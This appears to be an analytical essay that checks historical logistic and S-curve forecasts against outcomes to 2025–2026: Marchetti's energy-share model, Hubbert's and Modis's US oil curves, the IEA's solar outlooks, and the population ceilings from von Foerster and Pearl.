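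Coal and oil together supplied 61% of the world's energy in 2025, compared with 13% in the model. The error for coal is even larger in absolute terms. In 1984 Marchetti expected the world to burn 80 billion tonnes of coal equivalent between 1975 and 2050, even if total energy use grew by 3% a year. At the 2025 rate, people burn that much in about 14 years.

The forecast for gas failed because the forecasts for coal and oil failed. Gas was the next source due to saturate, so its share was calculated as whatever the other sources left. Coal at 10%, oil at 25%, nuclear energy at 10% and small shares for wood and solfus left 52% for gas. The forecast used no separate estimate of gas supply or demand.

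Some national forecasts were wrong by even more. Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Belgium by 2000, and wondered what fuel cars would use. Oil was still Germany's largest energy source in 2000.

The forecast for nuclear energy was cautious when others expected far more, and its lower figure of 6% for 2000 was about right. In 1974, according to Smil, the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had 81.5 that year. Nuclear energy then lost share instead of following the logistic curve upwards.

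Solfus is harder to judge because the forecast changed. The 1984 paper puts it at 10% in 2030, but in the same paper Marchetti wrote that "soft" energies had "essentially no chance for the next fifty years", so he presumably expected most of it to come from fusion. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, notes that a chart Marchetti published in 1987 has solfus reaching 1% only in the mid-2020s. Solar power alone had passed 1% by 2025. Its share was about 2% counted as electricity, or 4% to 5% counted as the fuel needed to generate that electricity at 33% efficiency, the method Marchetti and Nakicenovic used for nuclear electricity.

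*Energy Forecasts* describes another logistic model in which, as in Marchetti's, coal becomes a minor energy source. In this 1996 model by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, coal falls to about 5% by 2050, while oil, gas and nuclear energy have about 30% each.

### Recognising the failure

H. B. Stewart pointed out in a 1989 book that the energy shares were flattening. In 2000 Smil argued that Marchetti was wrong to think nothing could influence the system. "After 1973, many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", he wrote, in a passage Devezas and colleagues quote. The forces he named were the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear energy, Japan's fading boom, the Soviet collapse and China's surprising gains in efficiency. Devezas and colleagues added the newer data to Marchetti's chart and found "an astonishing deviation", with nearly flat shares from the mid-1980s.

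In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, first published in 2019, Modis (2024) writes that coal and gas began to deviate from the model's lines in the mid-1960s. That was a decade before Marchetti's first paper on the subject, so his data already included the early deviations. Modis has used Marchetti's methods for much of his career, but he concluded that the model is "unquestionably no longer valid".

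The problem took a long time to recognize, partly because the model allowed for deviations. It assumed that the system always returns to its trend lines, so any gap between forecast and data could be treated as a temporary disturbance. American coal had been allowed 20 years to return. Modis recalls that supporters of the method expected the newer gaps to close soon as well, and that work from IIASA still used the unchanged model as late as 2002. Marchetti and Nakicenovic never said how large or long-lasting a gap would count against the model.

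### Why the substitutions stopped

Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution may not run to completion if parts of the market are "locked", meaning that the new technology is not a practical replacement for the old one there. If 20% of a market is locked, the new technology's ceiling is 80%, and the forecaster must again estimate an unknown ceiling.

Energy has many such segments. Smil calculated that replacing coal with charcoal in the world's iron smelting would take about 250 million hectares of tree plantations, half the forested area of Brazil. He reported that wood, charcoal and crop residues still supplied about 10% of the world's energy in the early 2000s, and that their use had roughly doubled during the twentieth century. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no world figures for fuel wood after 1950 and assumed little was in use. Their chart therefore overstated how completely coal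 had replaced wood, the oldest substitution in it.

Locked segments cannot explain the whole failure, though. They keep use of a declining fuel above some minimum, but much of the world's coal goes to power stations, where other sources can and do replace it. This replacement can also reverse. In 2025, the Energy Institute reports, a 50% rise in US gas prices led power companies to switch from gas to coal, and US coal use grew by 10%. A model in which prices do not affect declining fuels and those fuels never recover cannot reproduce such a change.

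Devezas and colleagues tried to preserve the substitution model by treating energy efficiency as a competitor to fuels, since better insulation or a better engine can replace fuel much as gas can replace coal. They measured efficiency by economic output per unit of energy, which rose by about 45% worldwide between 1970 and 2000. If a fuel supplies 45% of the energy and output per unit of energy has risen by a factor of 1.5, they credit the fuel with 30% and efficiency with the other 15 percentage points. After this adjustment, the share of fossil fuels continues to decline and efficiency takes the share they lose.

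The adjustment reflects a real change after 1973, when people met part of their needs by using energy more efficiently. But it makes the fossil share fall whenever output per unit of energy rises, even if the fuel mix stays the same. The smooth curves up to 2020 also relied on an official US projection of nearly constant fuel shares and efficiency gains of 2% a year. Marchetti had forecast the shares of actual fuels, and these are still as far from his lines as they were before the adjustment.

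Regrouping the fuels is another way to recover straight lines. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas because companies often extract both with similar technology and move them through pipelines. This produced a more regular sequence of substitutions up to 1974. Modis instead combined oil with coal, as the dirtier fuels, and gas with hydroelectricity, as the cleaner sources. He acknowledged that the substitution model worked only after this grouping.

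Both groupings have a reasonable justification, so an analyst could choose either. There are 45 ways to sort six sources (coal, oil, gas, hydroelectricity, nuclear energy and other renewables) into two pairs and two single sources. An analyst who can choose among them has a good chance of finding one that produces straight lines. Those lines are weak evidence about the future unless they also predict data that the analyst didn't use to choose the grouping.

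### Modis's replacement forecasts

Modis made two new sets of forecasts, the first using data up to 2017 and the second using data up to 2020. Each combines a logistic for total energy use with a substitution model for the shares. In the table, "renewables" means wind, solar, geothermal energy, biomass and waste, but not hydroelectricity.

| | 2025, data to 2017 | 2025, data to 2020 | 2050, data to 2017 | 2050, data to 2020 |
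|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 61% | 54% | 56% | 30% |
| Gas and hydroelectricity | 33% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Renewables | 1.6% | 10% | 5.4% | 28% |
| Total energy | 607 EJ | 620 EJ | 720 EJ | 773 EJ |

The earlier forecast of total energy for 2025, 14,498 million tonnes of oil equivalent (607 EJ), is within about 1% of the Energy Institute's figure, partly because of a change in accounting. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* that the Statistical Review used to count clean electricity as the fossil fuel needed to generate the same amount. Since 2025 it has counted wind, solar and hydroelectricity only as the electricity they supply, which lowers the total.

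Modis had fitted his curve to data on the old basis. If fossil-fuelled power stations turn 40% of their fuel into electricity and hydroelectric plants supply about a seventh of the world's power, the total for 2025 on that basis is roughly 650 EJ. His forecast is then about 7% too low, outside his 90% confidence margin of +3.2%. That is still a respectable result, but total energy changes slowly, and repeating Modis's figure for 2018 would have come within 7% of the Energy Institute's new total.

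Modis's ceiling for total energy use was less stable than the forecast for 2025. He first put the inflection point in 1997, give or take 3 years, and judged that the data to 2017 covered 70% of the curve. With data to 2020, he moved the inflection point to 2005 and lowered the coverage to 62%. The implied ceiling rose from about 800 EJ to about 940 EJ, an increase larger than the 14% margin he had attached to the first estimate. The two curves differ by only 2% in 2025, so the near-term forecast gave little indication that the ceiling was uncertain. Both the later inflection point and the higher ceiling are typical of such revisions.

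The forecasts for renewables changed far more. In the earlier version, renewables grew only at the expense of nuclear energy and reached 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. Wind and solar alone supplied about 3.3% in 2025, even counting only the electricity they generated. This was twice the 1.6% that Modis forecast for all renewables except hydroelectricity, and close to the 3.7% he expected in 2040.

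Modis attributes the later version's different results to its data, which BP, then the publisher of the Statistical Review, had restated in exajoules. But a change of units cannot alter a share, because it multiplies every source by the same factor. The later version must have counted the newer renewables differently, because their share jumps from a forecast of 1.2% for 2020 in the earlier paper to 7% for 2022 in the later one. BP had not simply raised all non-fossil electricity, since hydroelectricity has about 7% in both versions.

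Modis also changed which source received the remainder. In the earlier version, he fitted a straight line to renewables and gave the remainder to nuclear energy. In the later one, he extended the lines for the other sources and gave the remainder to renewables. He based the lines for nuclear energy and for coal and oil only on data from 2012 to 2020. The forecast of 28% for renewables in 2050 therefore depends mostly on how fast coal and oil decline, as Marchetti's 52% for gas did.

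The later version's 2025 forecasts for wind and solar power were very accurate, including its forecast that solar would overtake wind. Modis expected the two to supply 50 EJ, and they supplied almost exactly that on the old accounting basis. He was less accurate about coal and oil, which they were supposed to displace. He expected coal and oil to have begun a slow decline and to supply 332 EJ, but both reached record levels and together supplied 367 EJ. Their combined use would have to fall by about 1.8% a year from 2025 to reach his figure of 233 EJ for 2050. In 2025, oil use grew by 1.3% and coal use by 0.7%, according to the Energy Institute.

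## US oil and solar power: ceilings forecast too early

Unlike market shares, oil production and solar capacity have no obvious ceiling, so forecasters have to estimate one. Geologists supplied the estimate for US oil. It predicted a famous production peak almost to the right date, but a new drilling technique made it obsolete decades later. For solar power, forecasters inferred from government policy or the shape of the curve that growth would level off, but actual growth soon exceeded their forecasts.

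### Hubbert's curve for American oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert started from the fact that the oil in the ground is a fixed stock. Yearly production must begin at zero, pass through one or more peaks and return to zero, and the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced. An estimate of the recoverable total therefore fixes the area, which limits the shapes the rest of the curve can take. In 1956 Hubbert drew the curves by hand and counted squares to measure the area. He did not use the logistic, which would have put the peak at the point where half the total had been produced.

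Hubbert estimated that the United States had 150 billion barrels of recoverable oil in total, based mainly on geologists' surveys of the land and the seabed. The country had already used slightly more than 50 billion. The rest had to cover both the continuing rise in production and a long decline, because old fields empty slowly, so the peak had to come soon. He placed it at about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed the peak only until about 1970. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* describes the extra 50 billion as an arbitrary allowance for better technology.

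Government geologists thought the total was far higher. In a 1962 letter quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called an estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative. With that much oil, production could have kept rising for decades. The dispute lasted into the 1970s, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*.

Hubbert won the argument when monthly US oil production peaked in November 1970, at about 10 million barrels a day. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* reports output of 3.5 billion barrels for the year, compared with the 3 billion on his higher curve. By then Americans had extracted about 96 billion barrels, close to half of the 200 billion that curve assumed. Production fell for most of the next four decades, and by 2008 it was about half its 1970 level.

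Drillers then turned to fracking, which pumps fluid into dense rock at high pressure to crack it and release the oil. Yearly US output passed its 1970 level in 2018 and reached 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. That was the highest any country had recorded, according to *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Cumulative production is now more than 250 billion barrels.

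Hubbert's total included only the oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time, about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak without moving the peak. He also knew that a new technique could start a second rise. In Illinois, production from fields found by surface geology had peaked by about 1910, and a larger peak followed in 1940 after prospectors began using the seismograph. His national curve had only one peak. The date he gave was good, but he based it on a ceiling that applied only to 1950s technology.

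### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert applied the same method to the world. With a recoverable total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum production rate about two and a half times that of 1956, he calculated that production would peak in about 2000. The estimates behind that total were already changing. A survey from around 1950 had estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East, and Hubbert had to raise this to 375 billion, which he called a rough order of magnitude.

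Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak at roughly 35 to 40 million barrels a day. The world used 103 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and has now produced more than the 1,250 billion barrels he estimated it would ever produce.

Later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production went on rising, as Sandberg and colleagues showed by plotting the date of each forecast against the peak date it gave. Some forecasters used methods other than S-curve fitting. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that the conditions for curve fitting were unusually good, since production data are plentiful and the stock of oil is finite. If the method fails here, it is hard to trust it for technologies with shorter records and no known stock.

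The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 makes later production figures harder to interpret. A fall in world production this year would reflect a war and a blocked shipping route, and would show very little about how much oil remains.

### Modis's two logistics

Using data up to spring 2018, Modis found that US oil production had followed the bell curve closely until about 2008. He treated fracking as a "mutation" that had created a new species, and fitted separate logistic curves to the cumulative output of conventional and shale oil.

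The conventional curve was 85% complete, with its midpoint in June 1976. Using tables he had compiled with Debecker, Modis put the uncertainty of its ceiling at ±2.8%, with 95% confidence. The shale curve was 30% complete, and the uncertainty of its ceiling was ±30% at the same confidence level. Its midpoint, when output would be highest, was February 2021, give or take a year and a half. He forecast the following output, in millions of barrels a year.

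| | Conventional | Shale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,075 | 2,980 | 4,055 |
| 2025 | 864 | 2,037 | 2,900 |
| 2030 | 688 | 651 | 1,338 |
| 2050 | 260 | 1.7 | 262 |

US oil production in 2025 averaged 13.586 million barrels a day, according to the EIA series that Rigzone's *DOI Says USA Energy Production Hit Record Levels in 2025* quotes. That is 4,959 million barrels for the year, 71% more than Modis forecast. By September the EIA had revised the daily figure to 13.7 million, and its *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecast 13.8 million for 2026.

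The ±30% error band applies to all the shale oil that wells will ever produce, not to a single year's output. Modis's yearly figures imply a ceiling of about 40 billion barrels, so the band runs from 28 to 52 billion. About 12 billion had been produced by April 2018. From then until the end of 2025, all US wells together produced roughly 34 billion barrels. Even if every barrel had been shale oil, the cumulative total would be about 46 billion, still below the band's upper limit. Shale supplies roughly two-thirds of US crude, and if output merely stays level, the cumulative total will pass 40 billion barrels around the end of 2027 and 52 billion in about 2031.

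The forecast range of dates for the peak implied that shale output would be falling by the autumn of 2022 at the latest. Instead, total US production set records in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with most of the growth in the Permian, the largest shale region.

The uncertainty in the shale ceiling cannot account for the error in the 2025 forecast either. A logistic that matches Modis's shale figures for 2018 but has a ceiling of 52 billion barrels gives about 3.1 billion barrels in 2025. Adding his conventional oil brings the total to about 3.9 billion, still a fifth too low. The conventional forecast must also have been wrong. It was 2.4 million barrels a day, but Alaska and the offshore fields in the Gulf alone supplied 2.3 million, going by the regional shares in EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). That would leave almost nothing for all the other conventional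 wells in the country. The 2.8% margin looked tight because it was a share of total production, most of which had already happened, but it amounted to nearly a fifth of the 15% still to come.

Modis could explain why the single bell curve failed after 2008 by saying that a new species, fracking, had arrived. The same explanation does not work for 2025, because he had fitted a curve to fracking. He had also written that technological breakthroughs, new discoveries and the actions of environmentalists were already "folded in" to the curve. He left prices out on principle because he considered them too unstable to follow a natural-growth curve, although oil companies drill more when prices rise.

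### The International Energy Agency's solar outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For much of the 2010s, its main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying near their latest level for decades. Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology charted these projections against the actual figures, which kept rising while each projection stayed roughly flat. The 2018 outlook projected that installations would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), although the industry had installed 97 GW in 2017.

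An earlier outlook, described in RenewEconomy's *IEA misses the point on solar*, projected average additions of 26 GW a year for 23 years, slightly less than the industry had installed in 2011. The 2010 outlook projected that total capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024, but pv magazine reported that the world got there in January 2015. The table compares several projections of yearly additions with actual additions. The figure of about 600 GW for 2025 comes from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Other bodies' counts differ somewhat, partly because they measure capacity differently.

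| Projection | Additions projected | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook of the early 2010s | 26 GW a year on average to 2035 | 40 GW in 2014, 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 outlook | 90 GW a year by 2035 | 109 GW in 2019, 150 GW in 2021, about 600 GW in 2025 |
| Forecast for 2020 | just over 90 GW | almost 135 GW |
| 2022 outlook, net-zero scenario | peak of 657 GW in 2040 | about 600 GW in 2025 |

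The net-zero scenario, the agency's most ambitious, described a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. The figure for that scenario comes from a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who reviewed all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, so its large errors for solar did not come from a general inability to model energy.

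The IEA replies in *Context and scenario design* that its outlooks present scenarios and that "none of the scenarios are forecasts". Its main scenarios assume that governments keep to existing or announced policies. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, it calculated that the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. It warned that without stronger policies the market "may stagnate or decline", as onshore wind had recently done despite falling costs.

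This defence is partly valid. China raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW, set in 2016, and a scenario that holds policy fixed isn't refuted when a government multiplies its target by 58. But the agency also publishes short-term forecasts that are intended as predictions. One of them predicted that annual solar additions would fall from 109 GW in 2019 to just over 90 GW in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. They rose to almost 135 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Expects 145 GW Global Solar PV Additions In 2021*. The pandemic gave the IEA a reason for caution that year, but the forecast was too low, as the agency's solar projections usually were.

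The scenarios also had internal problems. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, Koomey asked why growth should stop if the policies supposedly driving it stayed the same. He added that twenty years of installing panels at a steady rate would lower their cost, which ought to raise sales. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* attributed the projected halt in growth partly to the agency's model, which started with costs that were too high and therefore projected too little solar. Because costs in the model fell only as capacity grew, they stayed high.

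Assuming a constant growth rate was a better guide, at least for a while. The IEA had presented this assumption almost as an absurdity, calculating that if solar additions kept growing by 27% a year, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The trend was too high for 2020. For 2025 it gives about 656 GW, which is within 10% of the actual figure, while the 2018 outlook was too low by a factor of about six.

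Another exponential extrapolation was far too high. Solar electricity grew at a relative rate of 35% a year from 1997 to 2016. Continued growth at that rate from the 2016 level would have given more than 7,500 terawatt-hours in 2025, but panels generated about 2,700. The result of an extrapolation depends on which years define the trend, and the early years of solar power, when the industry was tiny, had growth rates that a large industry could not sustain.

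### Logistic fits to wind and solar

The IEA's flat lines represented constant yearly additions, which make total capacity grow in a straight line. The outlooks therefore implied that growth had reached its maximum speed, but they were not S-curves fitted to data and set no ceiling on capacity. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) estimated ceilings by fitting logistic curves to data up to 2015.

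| | Capacity in 2015 | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) | Fitted inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, world | 229 GW | 314–397 GW | 2013–2014 |
| Wind, world | 433 GW | 640–832 GW | 2013–2015 |
| Wind and solar combined | 662 GW | 1,218–1,633 GW | 2015–2017 |
| Solar, Europe | 97 GW | 95–104 GW | 2010–2011 |

Solar capacity passed the top of the paper's interval around the end of 2017, about a year after the paper appeared online. In the paper's most optimistic case, which included the industry's forecasts, wind and solar together levelled off at 1,800 GW in about 2030. Solar alone had reached 1,600 GW by the end of 2023 and about 2,800 GW two years later.

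The combined fit shows the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe, putting the fastest growth at the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the size at that time. The paper's data also gave reason to doubt the solar fit. If growth had peaked in 2013 or 2014, additions should have been shrinking by 2015, but they rose from 39 GW in 2014 to 51 GW in 2015, the largest figure in the series.

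Hansen and colleagues had tested their method on older technologies by fitting logistics to pre-1985 data for European hydropower and for nuclear power. The estimated ceilings were within 20% of the eventual levels. But their fits to the full data put the inflection points in the late 1960s for hydropower and in 1982 or 1983 for nuclear. A ceiling is much easier to estimate after the inflection point, so the test could not show that the method works earlier.

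Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, traced the forecast ceiling on solar power to the way the curve had been fitted. An ordinary fit minimises errors in gigawatts, so when a quantity grows a hundredfold, the last few points outweigh all the others. Rypdal instead fitted the logarithm of solar electricity consumption, so that a 10% error counted equally in every year. The fit kept improving as he raised the ceiling, and the best curve was an exponential with no ceiling. For wind, he found a ceiling less than 50% above the level at the time, which he considered unrealistically low.

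He also questioned the evidence that wind's percentage growth was falling. A good or bad year for the industry tends to be followed by similar ones, and he estimated that deviations from the trend lasted about four years. Nineteen yearly growth rates therefore contained no more than five independent observations, too few to establish a decline. In *Interactive comment on "Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector*, a response to an earlier draft, Hansen and Aksnes (2017) said that the 2016 data strengthened the case for a slowdown. They agreed that the uncertainties were huge and that only future data would settle the matter.

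They were right that solar's percentage growth had slowed over the long run, as the failed exponential forecast for 2025 shows. But falling percentage growth alone does not indicate a nearby ceiling. Rypdal preferred a curve on which percentage growth keeps falling but never reaches zero, so total capacity has no ceiling.

Europe shows that waiting for more data may not solve the problem, since data from almost the whole of one S-curve revealed nothing about the next. Yearly solar additions there fell from 22 GW in 2011 to 7 GW in 2014, and the logistic appeared almost complete. Madsen and Hansen, in *Outlook of solar energy in Europe based on economic growth characteristics*, still saw clear signs of saturation at 110 GW. By the end of 2024 the European Union alone had more than 300 GW. The first period of growth had depended on generous subsidies, which governments cut, and the second came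 after panels had become much cheaper.

### Physical limits and economic ones

The oil forecasters were right that a physical limit existed, but they treated the oil that companies could recover with known methods as all the oil in the ground. Solar power faces no comparable physical limit at the levels in these forecasts. Ground-mounted panels need roughly 2 to 3 hectares per megawatt, so 397 GW would cover 8,000 to 12,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the area of Greece. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged that the resource was practically unlimited but suggested economic reasons for saturation. The most convincing is that panels in one region all produce at midday, which lowers the price their owners get for the electricity.

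That problem grows with solar's share of the world's electricity, which reached 8.7% in 2025. But its severity isn't fixed, because batteries can store midday power for the evening. Companies added almost 110 GW of battery storage in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, according to the IEA.

The agency's 2025 outlook again projects flat annual solar additions. Under current policies, they average 540 GW a year until 2035, about the same as in 2024, mainly because it is difficult to integrate more solar power into grids, pv magazine reports. Under stated policies, they average 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency's record is a reason to doubt these figures, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Additions grew by about a tenth in 2025, far less than the earlier trend of 27% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't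 Save You* uses Hoekstra's chart as an example of ceilings forecast too early, but it goes too far in the other direction when it says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year.

Forecasts of peak oil have similarly shifted their basis from geology to economics and policy. In the IEA's 2025 outlook, oil use peaks around 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. Under current policies, it does not peak before 2050, according to New Energy World's *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (2025). With the same oil in the ground, different assumptions about government policy move the peak by at least twenty years.

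## Population growth: the 2026 singularity forecast and the logistic ceilings

World population is the best-documented case of faster-than-exponential growth that later slowed. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population in November 2026. By that year, the world's population had already passed two ceilings that the biologist Raymond Pearl had calculated from logistic curves.

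### The formula for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when N becomes infinite. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola that solves y' = ky². Its relative growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so the population doubles each time half the remaining time passes.

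Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the 2026 date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins show how precisely the data determine the date if the population keeps following the hyperbola. Like Debecker and Modis's tables for the logistic, they don't include the risk that the chosen curve is wrong.

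Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, interprets the forecast as a prediction that the old pattern of growth was about to end, and points out that nobody expected an infinite number of people. Von Foerster and his colleagues did call for birth control that would reduce the average family to just over two children, but they were also confident that technology would keep up with the population for at least three more generations.

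The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with modern estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula as a percentage of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 92% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 88% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.45 billion | 89% |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.7 billion | 101% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 112% |
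| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 337% |

The formula underestimated the world's population for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. The prediction overtook the actual population at about that time, and the formula soon became useless. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

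The growth rate began to fall about three decades before the population dropped below the formula's forecast. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) dates the highest relative growth rate to 1962–63, when it was a little over 2% a year. The formula required only about 1.6% then, so the population pulled ahead of the forecast. By the mid-1970s the actual rate had fallen below the formula's rising one, but the population stayed ahead for another twenty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, although percentage growth had peaked 24 years before. In 2018 the formula required growth of 11% a year, and the actual rate was about a tenth of that.

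Korotayev dates the population's departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s instead of the 1990s, partly because he uses slightly different constants. He rounds the exponent to 1 and the singularity date to 2027, and raises the numerator from 179 billion to 215 billion. His curve is only 2% above the actual population in 1975 but 29% above it in 2000. Small changes to the formula can therefore shift the date when it appears to fail by two decades, but they don't change when the growth rate peaked.

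### Why the acceleration stopped

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed the hyperbolic growth to cooperation. Animals in a crowded space compete for food, but people can communicate and work together against natural dangers, so a larger population might grow faster. Later writers attributed the growth to technology. More people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people, who invent still more.

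In a simple model, this loop produces hyperbolic growth. Suppose the number of people the land can feed is proportional to the level of technology, and the population N always grows to that number. Suppose also that each person adds equally to the relative growth rate of technology, which is then cN, where c is a constant. Population must grow at the same relative rate, so N' = cN², whose solution is a hyperbola.

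The model requires every gain in output to increase the population. This stopped happening when parents chose to have fewer children even as they grew richer. Women averaged about five children in the early 1960s. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives 3.3 births per woman in 1990 and 2.3 in the United Nations' 2024 estimates. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself.

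Bradshaw and colleagues find that life expectancy increased throughout the period of falling growth while fertility declined, so rising death rates did not cause the slowdown. This fits poorly with the usual reading of a logistic ceiling as the point where food or space runs out. A shortage could still affect fertility indirectly, and they suggest that people who feel crowded may choose smaller families. But growth slowed much later in the poorest regions, starting only in about 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa, and they take this delay as evidence that economic development drove the change.

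A larger population may still produce more inventions, even though inventions no longer increase the population. In the simple model, technology grows exponentially once the population is constant, because its growth rate, cN, is constant too. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as cancelling the singularity, and suggests that AI could restart the feedback loop by turning money into researchers instead of waiting for people to have children.

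### Pearl and Reed's ceilings

In 1920 Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197 million and rose fastest at its inflection point in 1914, when the country had just under 99 million people. That was only six years before the paper appeared, and the ceiling was a little less than twice the 1920 population, as is usual for an early logistic fit.

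The forecast looked accurate for a generation. For 1950, forty years after the last census in the fit, the curve gives 149 million, and the census counted 151 million. Some of this accuracy was luck. The curve was about 3% too high in 1940, after the low birth rates of the Depression, and the postwar baby boom then pushed the population past it. By 1960 the curve was 11% too low. The United States passed the curve's ceiling of 197 million around the end of 1966 and now has about 342 million inhabitants, roughly 73% more.

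Pearl's ceilings for the world failed sooner. In 1924 he put the limit at about 2 billion, which the population passed by about 1930. In 1936 he and S. A. Gould raised it to about 2.6 billion, which the population passed in the early 1950s. A logistic was a poor model of world population in those years, because it requires the relative growth rate to fall as the population grows. Bradshaw and colleagues show that the world's rate tended to rise with population size from 1800 until the late 1940s.

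Resource-based estimates have not come much closer to an agreed ceiling. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a review of 94 published limits to world population, which ranged from 650 million to 288 billion. The median was 7.7 billion, which the world passed in about 2018. Some of the low figures assume a particular standard of living or level of technology, so exceeding them does not prove them wrong under those assumptions, but it does make them poor forecasts of where growth will stop.

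### Marchetti's moving limits

Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, kept the logistic curve but gave up the fixed ceiling. They argued that earlier fixed ceilings failed because people keep inventing ways to support more of themselves, while an animal population usually lives within constant limits. A major set of inventions can start a new logistic curve on top of the old one.

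They described England's population since 1541 as the sum of two curves. The first levelled off at 5 million, the limit under medieval technology, and the second added 48 million in the industrial era. For Japan, they used a base of 33 million before the country opened to Western technology in the 1860s and a later curve that added 103 million. Both fits followed the historical data closely.

Thirty years later, England has passed its ceiling of 53 million, which was roughly its population in the 2011 census, and now has about 59 million people. Japan never reached its ceiling of 136 million. Its population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has since fallen to about 123 million. A sum of rising logistics cannot reproduce this decline because it can only rise or level off.

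Marchetti and colleagues fitted four overlapping logistic curves to the population of the United States, then drew a larger logistic through their midpoints. The larger curve levelled off at about 390 million around 2100. They called the exercise "acrobatic" and admitted that other combinations of curves fitted equally well. This is a serious problem for successive S-curves, because the analyst can choose how many curves to use and when each one starts.

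Marchetti and colleagues also tried to forecast births and deaths separately. For Finland, they fitted fertility with a logistic curve that fell from 4.95 children per woman to 1.55, with its midpoint in 1926, but they needed an extra curve for the baby boom. They acknowledged that they could not tell from the fit whether another such departure was coming. Finnish fertility has since dropped below 1.55, to about 1.3.

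Their conclusion was far more cautious than Marchetti's earlier work on energy, in which he claimed to see a clock behind the data. They could not say whether humanity faced "runaway growth or slow implosion", and they thought that moving limits were probably the greatest obstacle to long-range population forecasts. The method can explain why an old ceiling failed, but it cannot provide a reliable new one without a way to predict the next major invention and its effect.

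Marchetti and colleagues observed that official forecasts also tended to go wrong after about 20 years. In 1951 the United Nations expected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people in 1980, but the actual number was 4.45 billion. Even the doomsday formula, at 4.0 billion, was closer. In 1992 the UN offered seven projections for 2150, from 4.3 billion to 694 billion. Its preferred figure of 11.5 billion assumed that fertility would settle at replacement level everywhere, which Marchetti and colleagues considered more soothing than justified.

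### The 1960s peak and the later one

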